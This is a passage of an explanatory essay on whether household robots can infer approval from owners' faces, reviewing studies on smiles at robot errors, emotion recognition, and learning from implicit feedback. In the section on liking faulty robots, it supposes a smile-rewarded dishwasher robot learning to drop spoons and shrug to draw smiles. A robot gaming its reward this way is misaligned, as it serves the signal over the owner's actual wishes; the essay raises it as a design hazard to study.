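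The reason people smile matters to an engineer. If owners smile because errors are funny, they should smile less as the errors become familiar. If they smile for their friends' benefit, the robot could check whether anyone else is in the room. Smiling to hide frustration would be the worst case, because an owner might keep smiling while her opinion of the robot's work steadily fell.

### Liking a robot that makes mistakes

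An owner may also feel warmth towards a robot that has just failed. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people answer questions from a small humanoid robot and then follow its instructions to build things out of LEGO. For 21 of them, the robot made eight planned errors, which included interrupting them, repeating a question six times, getting stuck on the word "yellow", and telling them to throw three blocks on the floor.

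Afterwards, people who had met the faulty robot rated its likeability at 4.30 out of 5 on average, while those who had met the flawless one rated it 3.93. All 21 people in the faulty robot's group had noticed its errors. Eighteen reacted visibly, for example by laughing, looking up at the robot or appearing annoyed, and the other three mentioned the errors in interviews. So people can notice a robot's mistakes and still like it. When a person smiles after a mistake, the smile may come from fondness for the robot, but a system that reads approval from faces will count it as approval of the mistake.

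The statistical evidence that people liked the faulty robot more is modest. The researchers compared three ratings, and only likeability differed significantly (p = .044). If errors had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about once in 23 comparisons. Mirnig and colleagues had predicted the greater liking from the pratfall effect, a finding from the 1960s that people can become more attractive after a blunder, perhaps because it makes impressive people seem more human. But participants rated the faulty robot slightly less human on average (1.97 compared with 2.33), though this difference was not significant. They may have liked it more just because it was more entertaining.

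Mirnig and colleagues also found no significant difference in people's ratings of the robot's intelligence. They describe an experiment by Marco Ragni and co-workers that more clearly separated people's enjoyment from their opinion of the robot. People competed with a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. They rated a faulty robot as less competent, reliable and intelligent than a flawless one, and performed worse against it, yet they enjoyed the interaction more.

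A robot's errors are less charming when they have consequences. Mirnig and colleagues mention two online surveys in which people judged robots from descriptions and rated them lower when they had failed somebody. Nobody in the LEGO study lost anything because a robot stuttered. An owner might be amused when her robot puts a fork in upside down, but much less so when it breaks a mug.

A robot can also affect how people respond to its failures. Giuliani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people threw a ball to a humanoid robot that tried to catch it. The people smiled more if the robot reacted to a missed catch, for example by shrugging its shoulders. A dishwasher robot that can shrug and receives +1 for every smile could therefore learn to drop a spoon and shrug, because this makes its owner smile more than putting the spoon away does, even though she wants clean dishes.

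### Which reactions separate failure from success?

In the hallway, grimaces and shocked faces were much better signs of failure than smiles. Grimaces followed nine of the 43 errors and never occurred without one. Shocked faces followed ten errors and appeared without an error in only one interaction. But neither reaction was reliable. About four in five errors drew no grimace, so a robot that waited for one before correcting itself would miss most of its mistakes.

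The shocked faces are somewhat unexpected, because people in laboratories rarely show the full surprised expression. One reason the coders in the coffee study reported them may be that they judged the expression as a whole and did not score separate action units. The coders could also see the robot's error in the video, which may have made them more likely to see shock in an ambiguous face.

In the dance study, the clearest sign of a mistake was a head shake, which averaged 0.21 for each wrong limb and 0.01 for each right one. Lowered brows also distinguished the two, averaging 0.26 and 0.06. This partly restores the frown's value as evidence, at least for a teacher who is standing still and watching a familiar dance. She has less need to lower her brows in concentration than an owner watching a robot handle her glasses.

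Of the reactions that occurred only during errors, the most common was helping the robot by hand, which followed 44% of errors. If the owner reaches into the rack and turns a plate round, the robot has better evidence of a mistake than her face is likely to provide. But the robot must be able to recognise the help. The coffee robot could not, and some people caused further errors by trying to help it.

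Looking away is harder to use as a sign that the robot has failed. People in the hallway often looked away while the robot was working correctly, usually because somebody was passing. Hayes's teachers did glance away more when the robot danced wrongly, at 0.42 times per limb compared with 0.24 when it danced correctly. People froze after 14% of the hallway errors, and Giuliani and colleagues also noticed freezing, but a frozen person and a calm observer may be hard to tell apart on camera.

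Even the more informative reactions often come late. In the coffee study, people first reacted an average of 19 seconds after they could have noticed the error, and the delay varied widely. By then a dishwasher robot might have moved on to another plate. A teacher's expression can also contradict her verdict. One of Hayes's participants frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again during a performance, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

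### When the robot keeps failing

The first error usually gets the biggest reaction. One of Barnard's participants laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor at the first mistake, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Hayes and colleagues had the impression that some teachers were amused by the robot's first mistake and reacted negatively to later ones. A robot that counts smiles as approval is therefore most likely to learn that an error was correct when the error is new. As the error becomes familiar, the robot should receive less mistaken reward for it, but a different error might amuse the teacher again.

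Reactions can become stronger if the robot does not correct an error. One coffee robot dropped its capsule, made the motions of inserting it anyway, and then brewed plain water. The first response was "Oh no", and soon afterwards somebody explained that the robot was unlikely to make coffee without a capsule. Of 22 errors that the robot did not fix immediately, 14 drew further reactions as the consequences became clear. In nine of those cases, the later reactions were more explicit than the first.

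People reacted differently when the robot made several separate errors in one visit, which happened in thirteen of the coffee interactions. They stepped in to help in nine of these and made negative remarks in seven. In six, they lost interest and looked at their phones, read the consent forms or walked away. Once people stop watching, the robot can no longer tell from their faces how it is doing, so a blank face after the tenth error doesn't mean the owner has come to accept the errors.

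Past errors can also change how people react to success. Seven people came back to the coffee robot at least once. Three of them had seen it fail before and reacted when it got the same step right, and one leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. The earlier failure had made a correctly placed capsule notable. Similarly, a robot's owner might smile when it drops a plate and again the next day when it doesn't.

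## How much does knowing the situation help?

A robot that has just handled a plate has information besides its owner's smile, including which object it was holding, where it was supposed to put it and often where the object ended up. Psychologists call such information context. A robot could use it to treat a smile after a crash differently from a smile after a neat placement. Context helps a great deal in guessing what people feel, but the face adds less when the situation already reveals a lot.

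### Faces of victory and defeat

People rely on context more than they realise. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov showed people photographs taken at moments of intense emotion, such as tennis players in victory or defeat (*Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, 2012). In one experiment, 15 people saw only the faces, 15 only the bodies and 15 both. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), the faces-only group did no better than chance, while the other two groups were far more accurate.

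The researchers then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and losers' faces on winners' bodies. Viewers usually judged by the body, yet 53% of people who saw a face and body together said they had relied on the face. Among people who only heard a description of the pictures, 80% expected to rely on the face alone, and nobody expected to rely on the body alone. An engineer who trusts faces because they seem easy to read may also be overestimating how much they reveal.

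The faces may still contain some information. Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues (2015), in *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?*, concluded that winners' and losers' faces do differ, but that viewers fail to use the differences. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, viewers asked to choose between winning and losing correctly identified about 63% of the losing faces and 62% of the winning ones, only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

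Todorov compares an intense expression to music played so loudly that it distorts. If he is right, milder expressions might be easier to tell apart. A dishwasher robot's owner seldom feels anything so intense, but mild feelings often don't show on the face at all.

In tennis, too, someone who knows who won a point can usually guess whether a player feels good or bad without looking at her. With few exceptions, the players in *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* reported positive emotions after winning a point and negative ones after losing. But they were more likely to show an emotion when they felt it strongly, and this held when the researchers analysed won and lost points separately. A robot that already knows a broken mug is bad might therefore learn from its owner's reaction how bad it was.

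### What players felt and what others saw

The most useful evidence comes from the split-or-steal game, in which a player who steals while her partner splits takes all ten lottery tickets. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by stealing, whatever the other does, but two players who both split do better than two who both steal.

Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025), in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, analysed games between 100 people. After the game, each player watched five-second clips of her own face, recorded just after each result appeared, and rated how she had felt from −50 to +50. She then rated her partner's feelings in the same way. For 400 of the 907 usable clips, the researchers also asked ten online workers, who knew the rules and the result, to rate the player's feelings.

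Smiling correlated at .147 with the players' own ratings, .208 with their partners' ratings, and .509 with the online workers' average rating. The online workers apparently treated a smile as much better evidence of pleasure than it was.

Part of this gap comes from averaging the workers' ratings. If two workers' ratings of the same clips typically correlated at .3, a single worker's ratings would have correlated with smiling at about .31, still twice the figure for the players.

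Partners had good reason to read each other correctly, since they were playing for prizes of £50 and £100, but their ratings correlated with the players' own at only about .40. Hoegen and colleagues had analysed the same games earlier and found that partners' accuracy did not improve over the ten rounds. But nobody told the partners whether their guesses were right, so they had little chance to learn.

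The result of the round also affected how players felt. They felt best after both had split, even though stealing from a partner who split earned twice as many tickets. Han and colleagues suggest that guilt may have made stealing less enjoyable. Compared with the players' own ratings, the online workers rated thieves as happier and players who had both split as less happy, perhaps because they assumed that more tickets meant more happiness.

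A robot could make the same kind of mistake if it knows exactly where it put a mug but not whether its owner wants mugs there.

Context also changed how partners interpreted faces. They took a smile as a sign of pleasure if the result was good for the person smiling, but largely ignored it if she had just lost all the tickets to a thief. But in the players' own ratings, more smiling went with slightly better feelings, and the researchers found no significant change in this link from one result to another.

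Before relying on a rule that tells a robot to ignore smiles after mistakes, an engineer should test it against teachers' own judgements. There is good reason for the rule, because people smile at faulty robots and web forms, and a difference too small to detect in the game could still exist. But the rule also matches what partners believed about smiles, and what the players said they felt did not support that belief.

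The players' ratings may also be unreliable because players saw their own faces and the result while rating how they had felt. They may have inferred their feelings from these, as a stranger would, which would make both the face and the context look more informative than they were. Private ratings during the game would have reduced this problem but might have interrupted the players' reactions.

### What does the face add?

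Players rated their own emotions, and Hoegen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in those ratings different sources of information could explain. Predictions that explained 100% of the variation would match every rating exactly.

| Source of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Player's facial movements | 8.8% |
| Partner's rating, after seeing the face and the result | 15.8% |
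| Player's facial movements and the result | 20.0% |
| The result alone | Not reported |

A simple formula that used the face and the result did slightly better than the partner. However, the researchers fitted the formula to the same clips they scored it on, so it would probably do worse with new players.

Adding the result to the face more than doubled the variation explained. But a robot already has the result, so the more useful comparison is how much the face adds to it. The figure missing from the last row would show this. If the face and the result contained completely separate information, the result alone would explain 11.2% of the variation, and the face would add 8.8 percentage points. They probably overlap, so the face probably adds less.

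For a robot learning from approval, the same comparison is:

added value of the face = accuracy with face and situation − accuracy with situation alone

Accuracy here means how often the robot correctly predicts whether its owner approves. Suppose she smiles at 30% of the placements she approves of and 10% of those she doesn't, whatever the object. The robot puts 200 plates in the rack, 100 upright and 100 tilted. She approves of 90 of the upright plates and 10 of the tilted ones. If the robot predicts approval for every upright plate and disapproval for every tilted one, it is right 180 times out of 200 without looking at her.

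If the robot already knows whether a plate is tilted or upright, seeing the teacher's face would not change its best prediction. She smiles at 12 tilted plates but approves of only three of them, so the robot should still predict disapproval. When she doesn't smile at an upright plate, she still approves far more often than not, so the robot should still predict approval.

Suppose the robot places 200 mugs. The teacher approves of 100, but the robot doesn't know what she likes about them. If it ignores her face, it can only guess and will be right about half the time. She smiles at 30 of the mugs she approves of and 10 of the others. If the robot predicts approval only when she smiles, it is right about 120 mugs, which are the 30 she approves of with a smile and the 90 she disapproves of without one.

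| What the robot uses | Plates predicted correctly | Mugs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Situation alone | 90% | 50% |
| Face alone | 60% | 60% |
| Face and situation | 90% | 60% |
| Added value of the face | 0 points | 10 points |

Her smiles are equally good evidence in both cases, but they improve the predictions only for the mugs. Accuracy ignores changes in confidence that leave the prediction the same. For example, a smile at a tilted plate raises the chance that she approves from 10% to 25%. A robot that saw many such smiles at similar plates could become less confident in its rule.

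The face is therefore most useful when the robot knows little about its owner's standards, as in its first weeks in a new home. But that is also when it knows least about her facial habits. It could start by assuming she wants what most owners want, then use her face to discover where she differs. If it misjudges what most owners want, as the online workers misjudged the thieves, its starting assumptions will be wrong.

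The teacher's face can also help when the robot is wrong about what happened. When the coffee robot in the hallway dropped its capsule and carried on, it would have recorded a normal cup of coffee. A shocked face at that moment would have been far more useful than one after an error the robot had already detected.

If a robot's mistakes are obvious in an experiment, a program that reads faces may appear to detect what people think, even though a record of the mistakes alone would predict their opinions just as well. A fairer test would show people the same action with the same result and check whether their faces predict who approves of it.

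### Whose opinion does the software predict?

Even where the face could add information, the software may have learned to predict how observers judge a face rather than what the person feels. Dawel and colleagues distinguish whether observers correctly judge a person's feelings from how they respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. Researchers need to know what the person felt to study accuracy, but most collections of facial expressions don't include this information, so they can show only whether observers agree with each other.

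A program trained on observers' labels learns to predict what observers would say. In the game, it would learn that smiles are strongly linked to pleasure, because the online workers thought so. If 90% of its answers matched the workers' labels, it would score 90%, however often the players disagreed with both.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined AffectNet and RAF-DB, two popular collections of internet images that people had labelled by emotion. Both collections supposedly show expressions from everyday life, but Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of their AffectNet sample and 35.3% of their RAF-DB sample to be posed.

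These percentages are rough. Khan and Stinson counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed, but raised cheeks are an unreliable sign of a genuine smile. For other expressions, they looked for signs of posing, such as a recognisable actor or a plain studio background. The percentages also don't describe the collections as a whole, because they sampled each emotion label equally and both collections contain far more happy faces than any other kind.

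In tests, two programs trained on these collections both sometimes gave smiling people a negative label, such as anger or sadness. Among the faces with negative labels, 23.4% of the people who looked white to observers were smiling, compared with 33% of those who looked Black and 37.7% of those who looked Southeast Asian. A robot that used these programs with a fixed table of rewards would give itself a negative reward for some of its owner's smiles, probably more often in some households than in others.

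Psychologists have relied even more heavily on posed faces. Dawel and colleagues report that four sources of photographs, nearly all posed, supplied two-thirds of the studies of face perception published between 2000 and 2020. They had 16 people rate how genuine and how natural each photograph looked, on scales from −7 to +7. A photograph counted as fake or unnatural if its average rating was below zero.

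| Posed emotion | Photographs that looked fake | Photographs that looked unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7% | 1% |
| Surprise | 45% | 14% |
| Sadness | 40% | 28% |
| Fear | 60% | 35% |
| Anger | 68% | 42% |
| Disgust | 72% | 47% |

The happy faces looked much more convincing than the others. In one of the four sources, the photographer had caught them during real interactions instead of asking people to pose. A system trained on such pictures might recognise an owner's real smile but miss her real anger, because it had learned to expect exaggerated anger. We can't tell from the ratings what anyone in the photographs felt, though, because "genuine" is also an observer's impression.

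Some newer collections contain no real people. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) describes a test built from 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which avoids the expense and privacy problems of photographing people. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions and agreed little on most of them. Because the portraits don't show real people, nobody can settle these disagreements by asking the subjects what they felt. A high score on this test would show that a program judges faces much as the experts do.

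### Showing a model the face and the scene

Vision-language models, which take images and text together, seem well suited to using context. An engineer can show one the owner's face and tell it that the robot has just dropped a plate. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, Han and Gratch (2025) tried something similar with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They gave it four frames from each of 100 split-or-steal clips, told it the result of the round, and asked how positive or negative the player's emotion was.

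They also tested systems that combined separate guesses from the face and the situation. Specialist face-reading software produced the first guess and GPT-4o-mini the second. The standard formula for combining them is:

P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | situation) / P(emotion)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An emotion gets a high probability if both the face and the situation point to it. Dividing by P(emotion), the emotion's overall frequency, avoids counting that frequency twice.

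In another version, Han and Gratch gave the face more weight when it moved more. They had found that people do this too. When people saw a very expressive face and also knew the result, 82% of their judgements were closer to those of people who saw only the face than to those of people who knew only the result. For the least expressive faces, the face and the result had about equal influence.

The table shows how well each system's estimates correlated with the average ratings of observers who had seen the clip and knew the result.

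| System | Face alone | Face and result | Face and result, with more weight on expressive faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .20 | .58 | .68 |
| EmoNet for the face, GPT-4o-mini for the result | .43 | .53 | .58 |
| Blueskeye for the face, GPT-4o-mini for the result | .56 | .65 | .62 |

Knowing the result helped all three systems. Giving extra weight to expressive faces helped two of them and slightly lowered the correlation for the third. Newer models would probably do better, particularly at reading the face, where GPT-4o-mini did worse than the specialist software.

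These are good results for predicting observers, but the study did not include the players' own feelings. Giving extra weight to expressive faces will make a program agree with observers more often, because observers also pay more attention to those faces. But in the same kind of game, expressive faces were linked to surprise, so the extra weight could make a robot worse at recognising approval.

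Han and Gratch also give no score for GPT-4o-mini with only the result as input. It might have scored nearly as well without the face, or much worse. A robot designer would need to know which before paying for the camera and asking an owner to accept it.

A wrong answer from such a model can also have different causes. *VIBE* (2025), which tests vision-language models on videos of conversations, separates cases where a model reports something that isn't in the video from cases where it detects a cue correctly but misinterprets it. If a robot misreads its owner's reaction to a chipped plate, it may have reported a grimace she never made, or it may have detected a real grimace but misinterpreted it because it had no information that the plate had belonged to her grandmother.

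## What have robots recovered from faces in experiments?

In the EMPATHIC experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether software could infer which events in a simple game were good or bad, using only viewers' reactions.

### Watching a taxi earn money

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

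The taxi was designed to drive badly. After each pickup or crash, it randomly chose a passenger, a roadblock or a parked car as its next target, and it sometimes switched targets on the way. The viewers therefore saw plenty of gains and losses, many of them unexpected.

Before training any software, the six researchers tested whether they could read the reactions themselves. Each watched one session from every viewer, with the viewer's face beside the game. Coloured masks hid the objects, so the researchers could see that the taxi had hit a certain kind of object, but not whether it was a passenger or a parked car. Each researcher then ranked the three kinds from best to worst.

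The researchers scored these rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the objects two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

Three objects make three pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores 1/3. Random rankings score 0 on average.

The six readers averaged .209, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reader averaged .569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to do clearly better than chance. The worst averaged −.176, slightly below guessing. The faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most readers could make little use of it. These readers had also designed the experiment and knew what the three rewards were, so strangers might have done worse.

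Two of the researchers then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, raised brow, lowered brow, nod, head shake and eye-roll. Lowered brows tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically about a second and a half after the event. Smiles were common but not strongly tied to either, so a taxi that counted every smile as +1 would have learned little about what its viewers wanted.

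The reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 were also very similar. A robot might therefore learn from a frown that something went wrong, but not how serious it was.

### What the software learned

Cui and colleagues next trained a small neural network to predict, from facial and head movements, which of the three rewards had just occurred. They tested it on a session from each viewer that they had left out of the training data. Its rankings of the three objects beat chance (p = .0024). They still beat chance, though less convincingly, when the network was trained without the gestures the researchers had marked by hand (p = .0207).

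The network generally did poorly on the same viewers that the human readers had found difficult. This suggests that some viewers showed little of what they felt about the taxi's performance, in which case there is a limit to how much better software would help.

The software had seen other sessions from all these people, so the researchers also tried it on ten new viewers. This time the taxi learned during the session. It kept a probability for each of the six possible rankings of the objects, updated these after each reaction, and drove according to the most likely ranking. In nine of the ten sessions, it did better than a taxi driving at random. In seven, it ended with a ranking that leads to optimal driving. If that means any ranking with passengers at the top, two of the six qualify, so guessing would have produced about three such sessions. The taxi became confident in only three sessions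 that passengers were best.

The new viewers were friends of the researchers, who ran these sessions at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unlike the original viewers, they were not paid and had not practised driving the taxi. Cui and colleagues suspect that both differences made the results worse. But people may be more expressive in a friend's experiment than in a stranger's.

In a third test, 14 of the original viewers watched a real robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The researchers kept the part of the network that separated good from bad, and averaged its output across all the viewers for each of eight robot movements. The resulting ranking of the movements agreed well with their actual rewards (tau = .70).

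The result is promising because the network had learned from a taxi game and had no information about the arm's task. But it pools the reactions of many people, and a dishwasher robot won't have 14 people watching it load the same plate. The network had also been trained on the same viewers' faces, so the test does not show that it would work with both a new task and a new person.

### Approval or money?

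Payment makes it hard to tell whether these faces show approval. Someone may frown at losing $5 without thinking that the taxi made a bad decision, or nod at a lucky pickup that followed a foolish route. The unpaid friends provide some evidence that the network detects more than reactions to winning or losing money. But they too may have been reacting to the taxi's score rather than judging its decisions.

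Cui and colleagues also tried to predict something closer to approval by training networks to estimate whether each action was the best one available, and how much better or worse it was than the alternatives. None did better on new data than a program that always gave the average answer. The researchers suspect a technical problem, because a face looks almost identical at two moments a fraction of a second apart, but the correct answers for those moments can differ. Faces may still carry this information, but the successful results concern events such as pickups and crashes, not the quality of the taxi's decisions.

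For a household robot, the difference matters most when good actions have bad results. Suppose the robot carefully puts a glass in the rack, and the glass breaks because it already had a crack. The owner's frown is good evidence that she is unhappy about the glass. If the robot treats the frown as disapproval of how it handled the glass, it will learn to avoid a good method.

The people watching the taxi also had no other task, whereas people in everyday settings are often busy with tasks of their own, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

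### Predicting a teacher's key presses

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring approval, because the teachers judged the agent's actions themselves. Visitors to an Amsterdam science museum spent up to 15 minutes teaching a TAMER agent to play a version of the video game Super Mario, using the usual keys for good and bad, while a camera filmed them. The analysis included 498 people from an original group aged 6 to 72.

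Some teachers were told that the agent would also learn from their faces, with happy expressions counting as praise and sad ones as criticism, but it learned only from the keys. Some also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent's score with those of agents that relatives or friends were teaching in the same room.

A neural network then predicted which key the teacher had pressed from the teacher's face in the second before and the second after each press. The researchers always tested it on people whose faces were not in the training data.

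| What teachers experienced | Key presses predicted correctly | Agent trained on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about faces, no leaderboard | 66% | Little better than with random feedback |
| Instruction to use their faces | 70% | Little better than with random feedback |
| Leaderboard | 73% | Little better than with random feedback |
| Instruction and leaderboard | 78% | Clearly better than with random feedback |

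The network did better than random guessing, which was right about half the time, so the faces carried real information. The first row is the best guide to implicit feedback, because these teachers were not told to express anything with their faces. The network got about one in three of their key presses wrong.

A working robot would probably do worse than the network's 66%. The researchers gave the network only moments when the teacher had pressed a key, so it never had to decide whether she was giving feedback. They also discarded the videos of 31 people because of problems such as talking, chewing gum or a covered face, all common in kitchens.

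Competition seems to have made faces easier to read. Teachers with a leaderboard moved their faces more, and in the last row the network predicted 78% of key presses. Like the taxi viewers' pay, the leaderboard gave people a personal stake. For example, a boy who grimaces when his agent falls into a pit may be upset mainly because his sister is now winning. His grimace would still help predict his key press, but it might disappear if he were teaching alone.

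Li and colleagues tested what an agent could learn from these predictions by replaying the recorded games with each key press replaced by the network's guess. With the most readable teachers, the agent reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 for an agent that received the correct key every time under the same conditions. Neither played well, since finishing one level of the game earns 100 points.

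The replay was also easier than live learning in one respect, because the sequence of situations was already fixed. It came from recorded games played by agents that had learned from the real key presses. In live learning, an agent that misreads a face would act on its mistake, get into new situations and draw new reactions.

The game's score is also an imperfect measure of success. In every condition, the agents improved at first and then got worse, even when they learned from correct key presses. Li and colleagues noticed that many teachers began by teaching Mario to run right, which earns points, and later tried to teach him things like collecting mushrooms, which earned none. An agent that followed its teacher's wishes could therefore lose points. Similarly, a dishwasher robot that learns to leave room for its owner's favourite pan may please her more even though it may load fewer plates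 per hour.

### Mistakes that don't show

The most discouraging result comes from *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of 40 people who each had six conversations about recipes with a robot head. The robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or said something irrelevant. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, so the researchers had each person's own judgment.

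People reported mistakes in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges. The researchers tried several programs for detecting these exchanges from video. They measured each program's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake than to a randomly chosen one without. The best program had an AUC of .48, where guessing gives .5 and a perfect program gives 1.

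To check whether the software was at fault, Janssens and colleagues trained the same type of program on short internet clips of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral. It reached an AUC of .78, which suggests that the program could detect confusion when people displayed it clearly, although the test used only about 28 clips.

Next, 17 people who knew nothing about the study watched 20 of the recipe exchanges without sound and tried to spot the mistakes. They were right 56% of the time on average, recognised the mistakes only half the time, and showed no agreement with one another. Only six of the clips contained a mistake, so answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, which was also the best score any of the 17 achieved.

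Six mistakes are too few to say how well people can do this in general. But the human and software results agree, and Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a robot's mistake without showing it. If so, the robot could not get a reward from the person's face because her face did not show her judgement, and a better camera or better software would not fix that.

The setting may have encouraged blank faces. The participants probably expected mistakes, the mistakes had no consequences for them, and the robot never responded to their disapproval. Janssens and colleagues also wonder whether the button made people less expressive. Fridlund's theory would predict this, because someone who can press a button to complain has less reason to scowl. Experimenters need the button to learn what people think, but it may change the faces they want to study.

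An earlier program by Trung and co-workers, mentioned in the same paper, did better. It used head and shoulder movements to detect when a robot giving LEGO instructions failed, with an AUC of up to .66. It was less effective when the robot broke social rules instead of failing technically, and with people it had not been trained on. The later study's irrelevant remark about a recipe is more like a broken social rule than a technical failure, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

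### Watching other people's failures

Physical accidents produce somewhat better results. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), people watched 30 short videos, ten of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten in which nothing went wrong. One clip showed a robot falling over while playing football. An ordinary camera filmed each viewer's face, and two infrared cameras on a neckband filmed it from below the chin. The final analysis included 25 viewers.

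When tested on viewers it had not been trained on, software using the ordinary camera correctly told reactions to failures from reactions to uneventful videos 60.6% of the time. With the neckband, the figure was 65.8%. Always answering "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time, because that share of the recorded frames came from the uneventful videos. The ordinary camera, which is what most robots would have, was therefore only very slightly better than always giving that answer.

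Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers adapted the software to one person. After training on 5% of a viewer's recordings, it correctly classified 78.8% of her other reactions with the ordinary camera and 84.7% with the neckband. A household robot could collect this much data from its owner within days.

However, Parreira and colleagues selected the 5% at random, so the software may have trained and tested on neighbouring moments of the same reaction. It could have succeeded partly by recognising how the viewer was sitting during a particular video. Training it on her reactions to some videos and testing it on her reactions to others would be a stricter test.

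In this study, the video determined the correct answer, so the software was supposed to answer "failure" even if the viewer enjoyed watching the robot fall over. That makes sense for a robot that needs only to find its errors, but it doesn't test whether the software could recognise disapproval.

### A robot that asks

A robot can also ask a question in response to a facial expression, without deciding what the expression means. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that did this while helping people assemble a bench and pack boxes. If someone's face or speech suggested a reaction to an error, and the arm had moved within the past three seconds, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" People could also report an error at any time.

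Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used one that relied only on their reports. The table shows the results for errors people said they noticed.

| Result | Bench assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by the robot that asked | 100% | 100% |
| Errors found by the robot that waited for reports | 100% | 91.7% |
| Errors first detected from a face | About 23% | About 46% |
| Average delay with the robot that asked | 9.0 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
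| Average delay with the robot that waited | 11.2 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

The perfect scores in the first row are for the whole system, not its face-reading software alone. In both tasks, people's words revealed most of the errors. In the assembly task, the robot that ignored faces also found every error, so reading faces saved at most a couple of seconds. Some of that time was saved because people reported errors sooner to the robot that asked questions.

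The questions also led one participant to report an error they had not planned to mention because they doubted that the robot could fix it. People tended to see unnecessary questions as a sign that the robot was paying attention. However, the study does not report how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong, and each person met it only once. People may like frequent unnecessary questions less after a month with the robot.

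Asking the teacher helps the robot learn because the answer is explicit. Even if a face is a poor guide to approval, the robot can still use it to decide when to ask. A mistake then leads to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong reward.

### Why is it easier to tell that something happened?

A robot can detect that its owner noticed something from almost any change in her face, such as a gasp, laugh, frown or sudden stillness. To detect approval, it needs a change that follows good actions more often than bad ones, or the reverse. In the taxi study, nods and lowered brows met this requirement, but smiles did not. The split-or-steal players likewise moved their faces more after unexpected results, whether good or bad for them.

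In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), researchers tried to predict how well people thought a robot had guided them through a virtual warehouse. They had ratings of how surprising the robot's behaviour was, but left them out because surprise can be positive or negative. Even reading the brain directly might not remove this ambiguity. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with recorded brain responses to robots that had violated people's expectations, but a robot can also violate expectations by doing unexpectedly well.

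Words are more specific than facial expressions. In the hallway study of the coffee robot, people spoke 135 sentences about its errors, and Stiber and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the sentences did more than indicate that an error had occurred. If someone suggests that the robot didn't press hard enough to puncture the capsule, it can learn what to change, while a shocked face would only give it a reason to check what it just did.

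Most experiments don't reveal this weakness because they compare errors with ordinary operation and include few pleasant surprises. Suppose an owner's face moves after eight in ten surprising events and never after routine ones. If every surprise in a test is a mistake, a program that treats any movement as a sign of one will never raise a false alarm. At home, half the surprises might be successes, such as the robot finding room for an awkward pan. Half the program's alarms would then be false, even though the owner reacts the same way and the program is unchanged.

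Still, detecting an event is not necessarily easy. The people who watched the recipe conversations couldn't do it. The hallway coders saw reactions to nearly every error, but they could also see the errors. The taxi and Mario programs didn't have to detect events, because the researchers marked when each one occurred. Cui and colleagues also failed to predict surprise from the taxi viewers' faces, though they calculated surprise from the taxi's options rather than asking the viewers whether they felt any.

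A direct comparison would need equally surprising good and bad actions, and the teacher's own evaluation of each. *REACT* (2024) would supply the evaluations, since its two datasets pair them with people's reactions to robots. An experimenter would still have to create the surprises, for example by having a robot that usually loads plates badly suddenly load one well.

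## How far should one smile change a robot's estimate of approval?

How much a robot should learn from its owner's smile depends on what it believed beforehand, and on how much more often she smiles when she approves than when she doesn't. Bayes' rule combines the two:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a chance of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 50% means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the facial movement is if the teacher approves than if she does not. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The owner smiled at 30% of the plates she approved of and 10% of the others, so her smile had a ratio of 3. Her smile at a tilted plate therefore raised the chance of approval only from 10% to 25%.

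### Real counts from the coffee robot

The coffee robot in the university hallway provides real data, but on errors rather than approval. The ratio here is therefore how often people made a given expression after an error, divided by how often they made it otherwise. Suppose the robot starts with an estimated 20% chance that its last action was an error.

| What the robot sees | After errors | Outside errors | Ratio | New chance of an error |
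|---|---|---|---|---|
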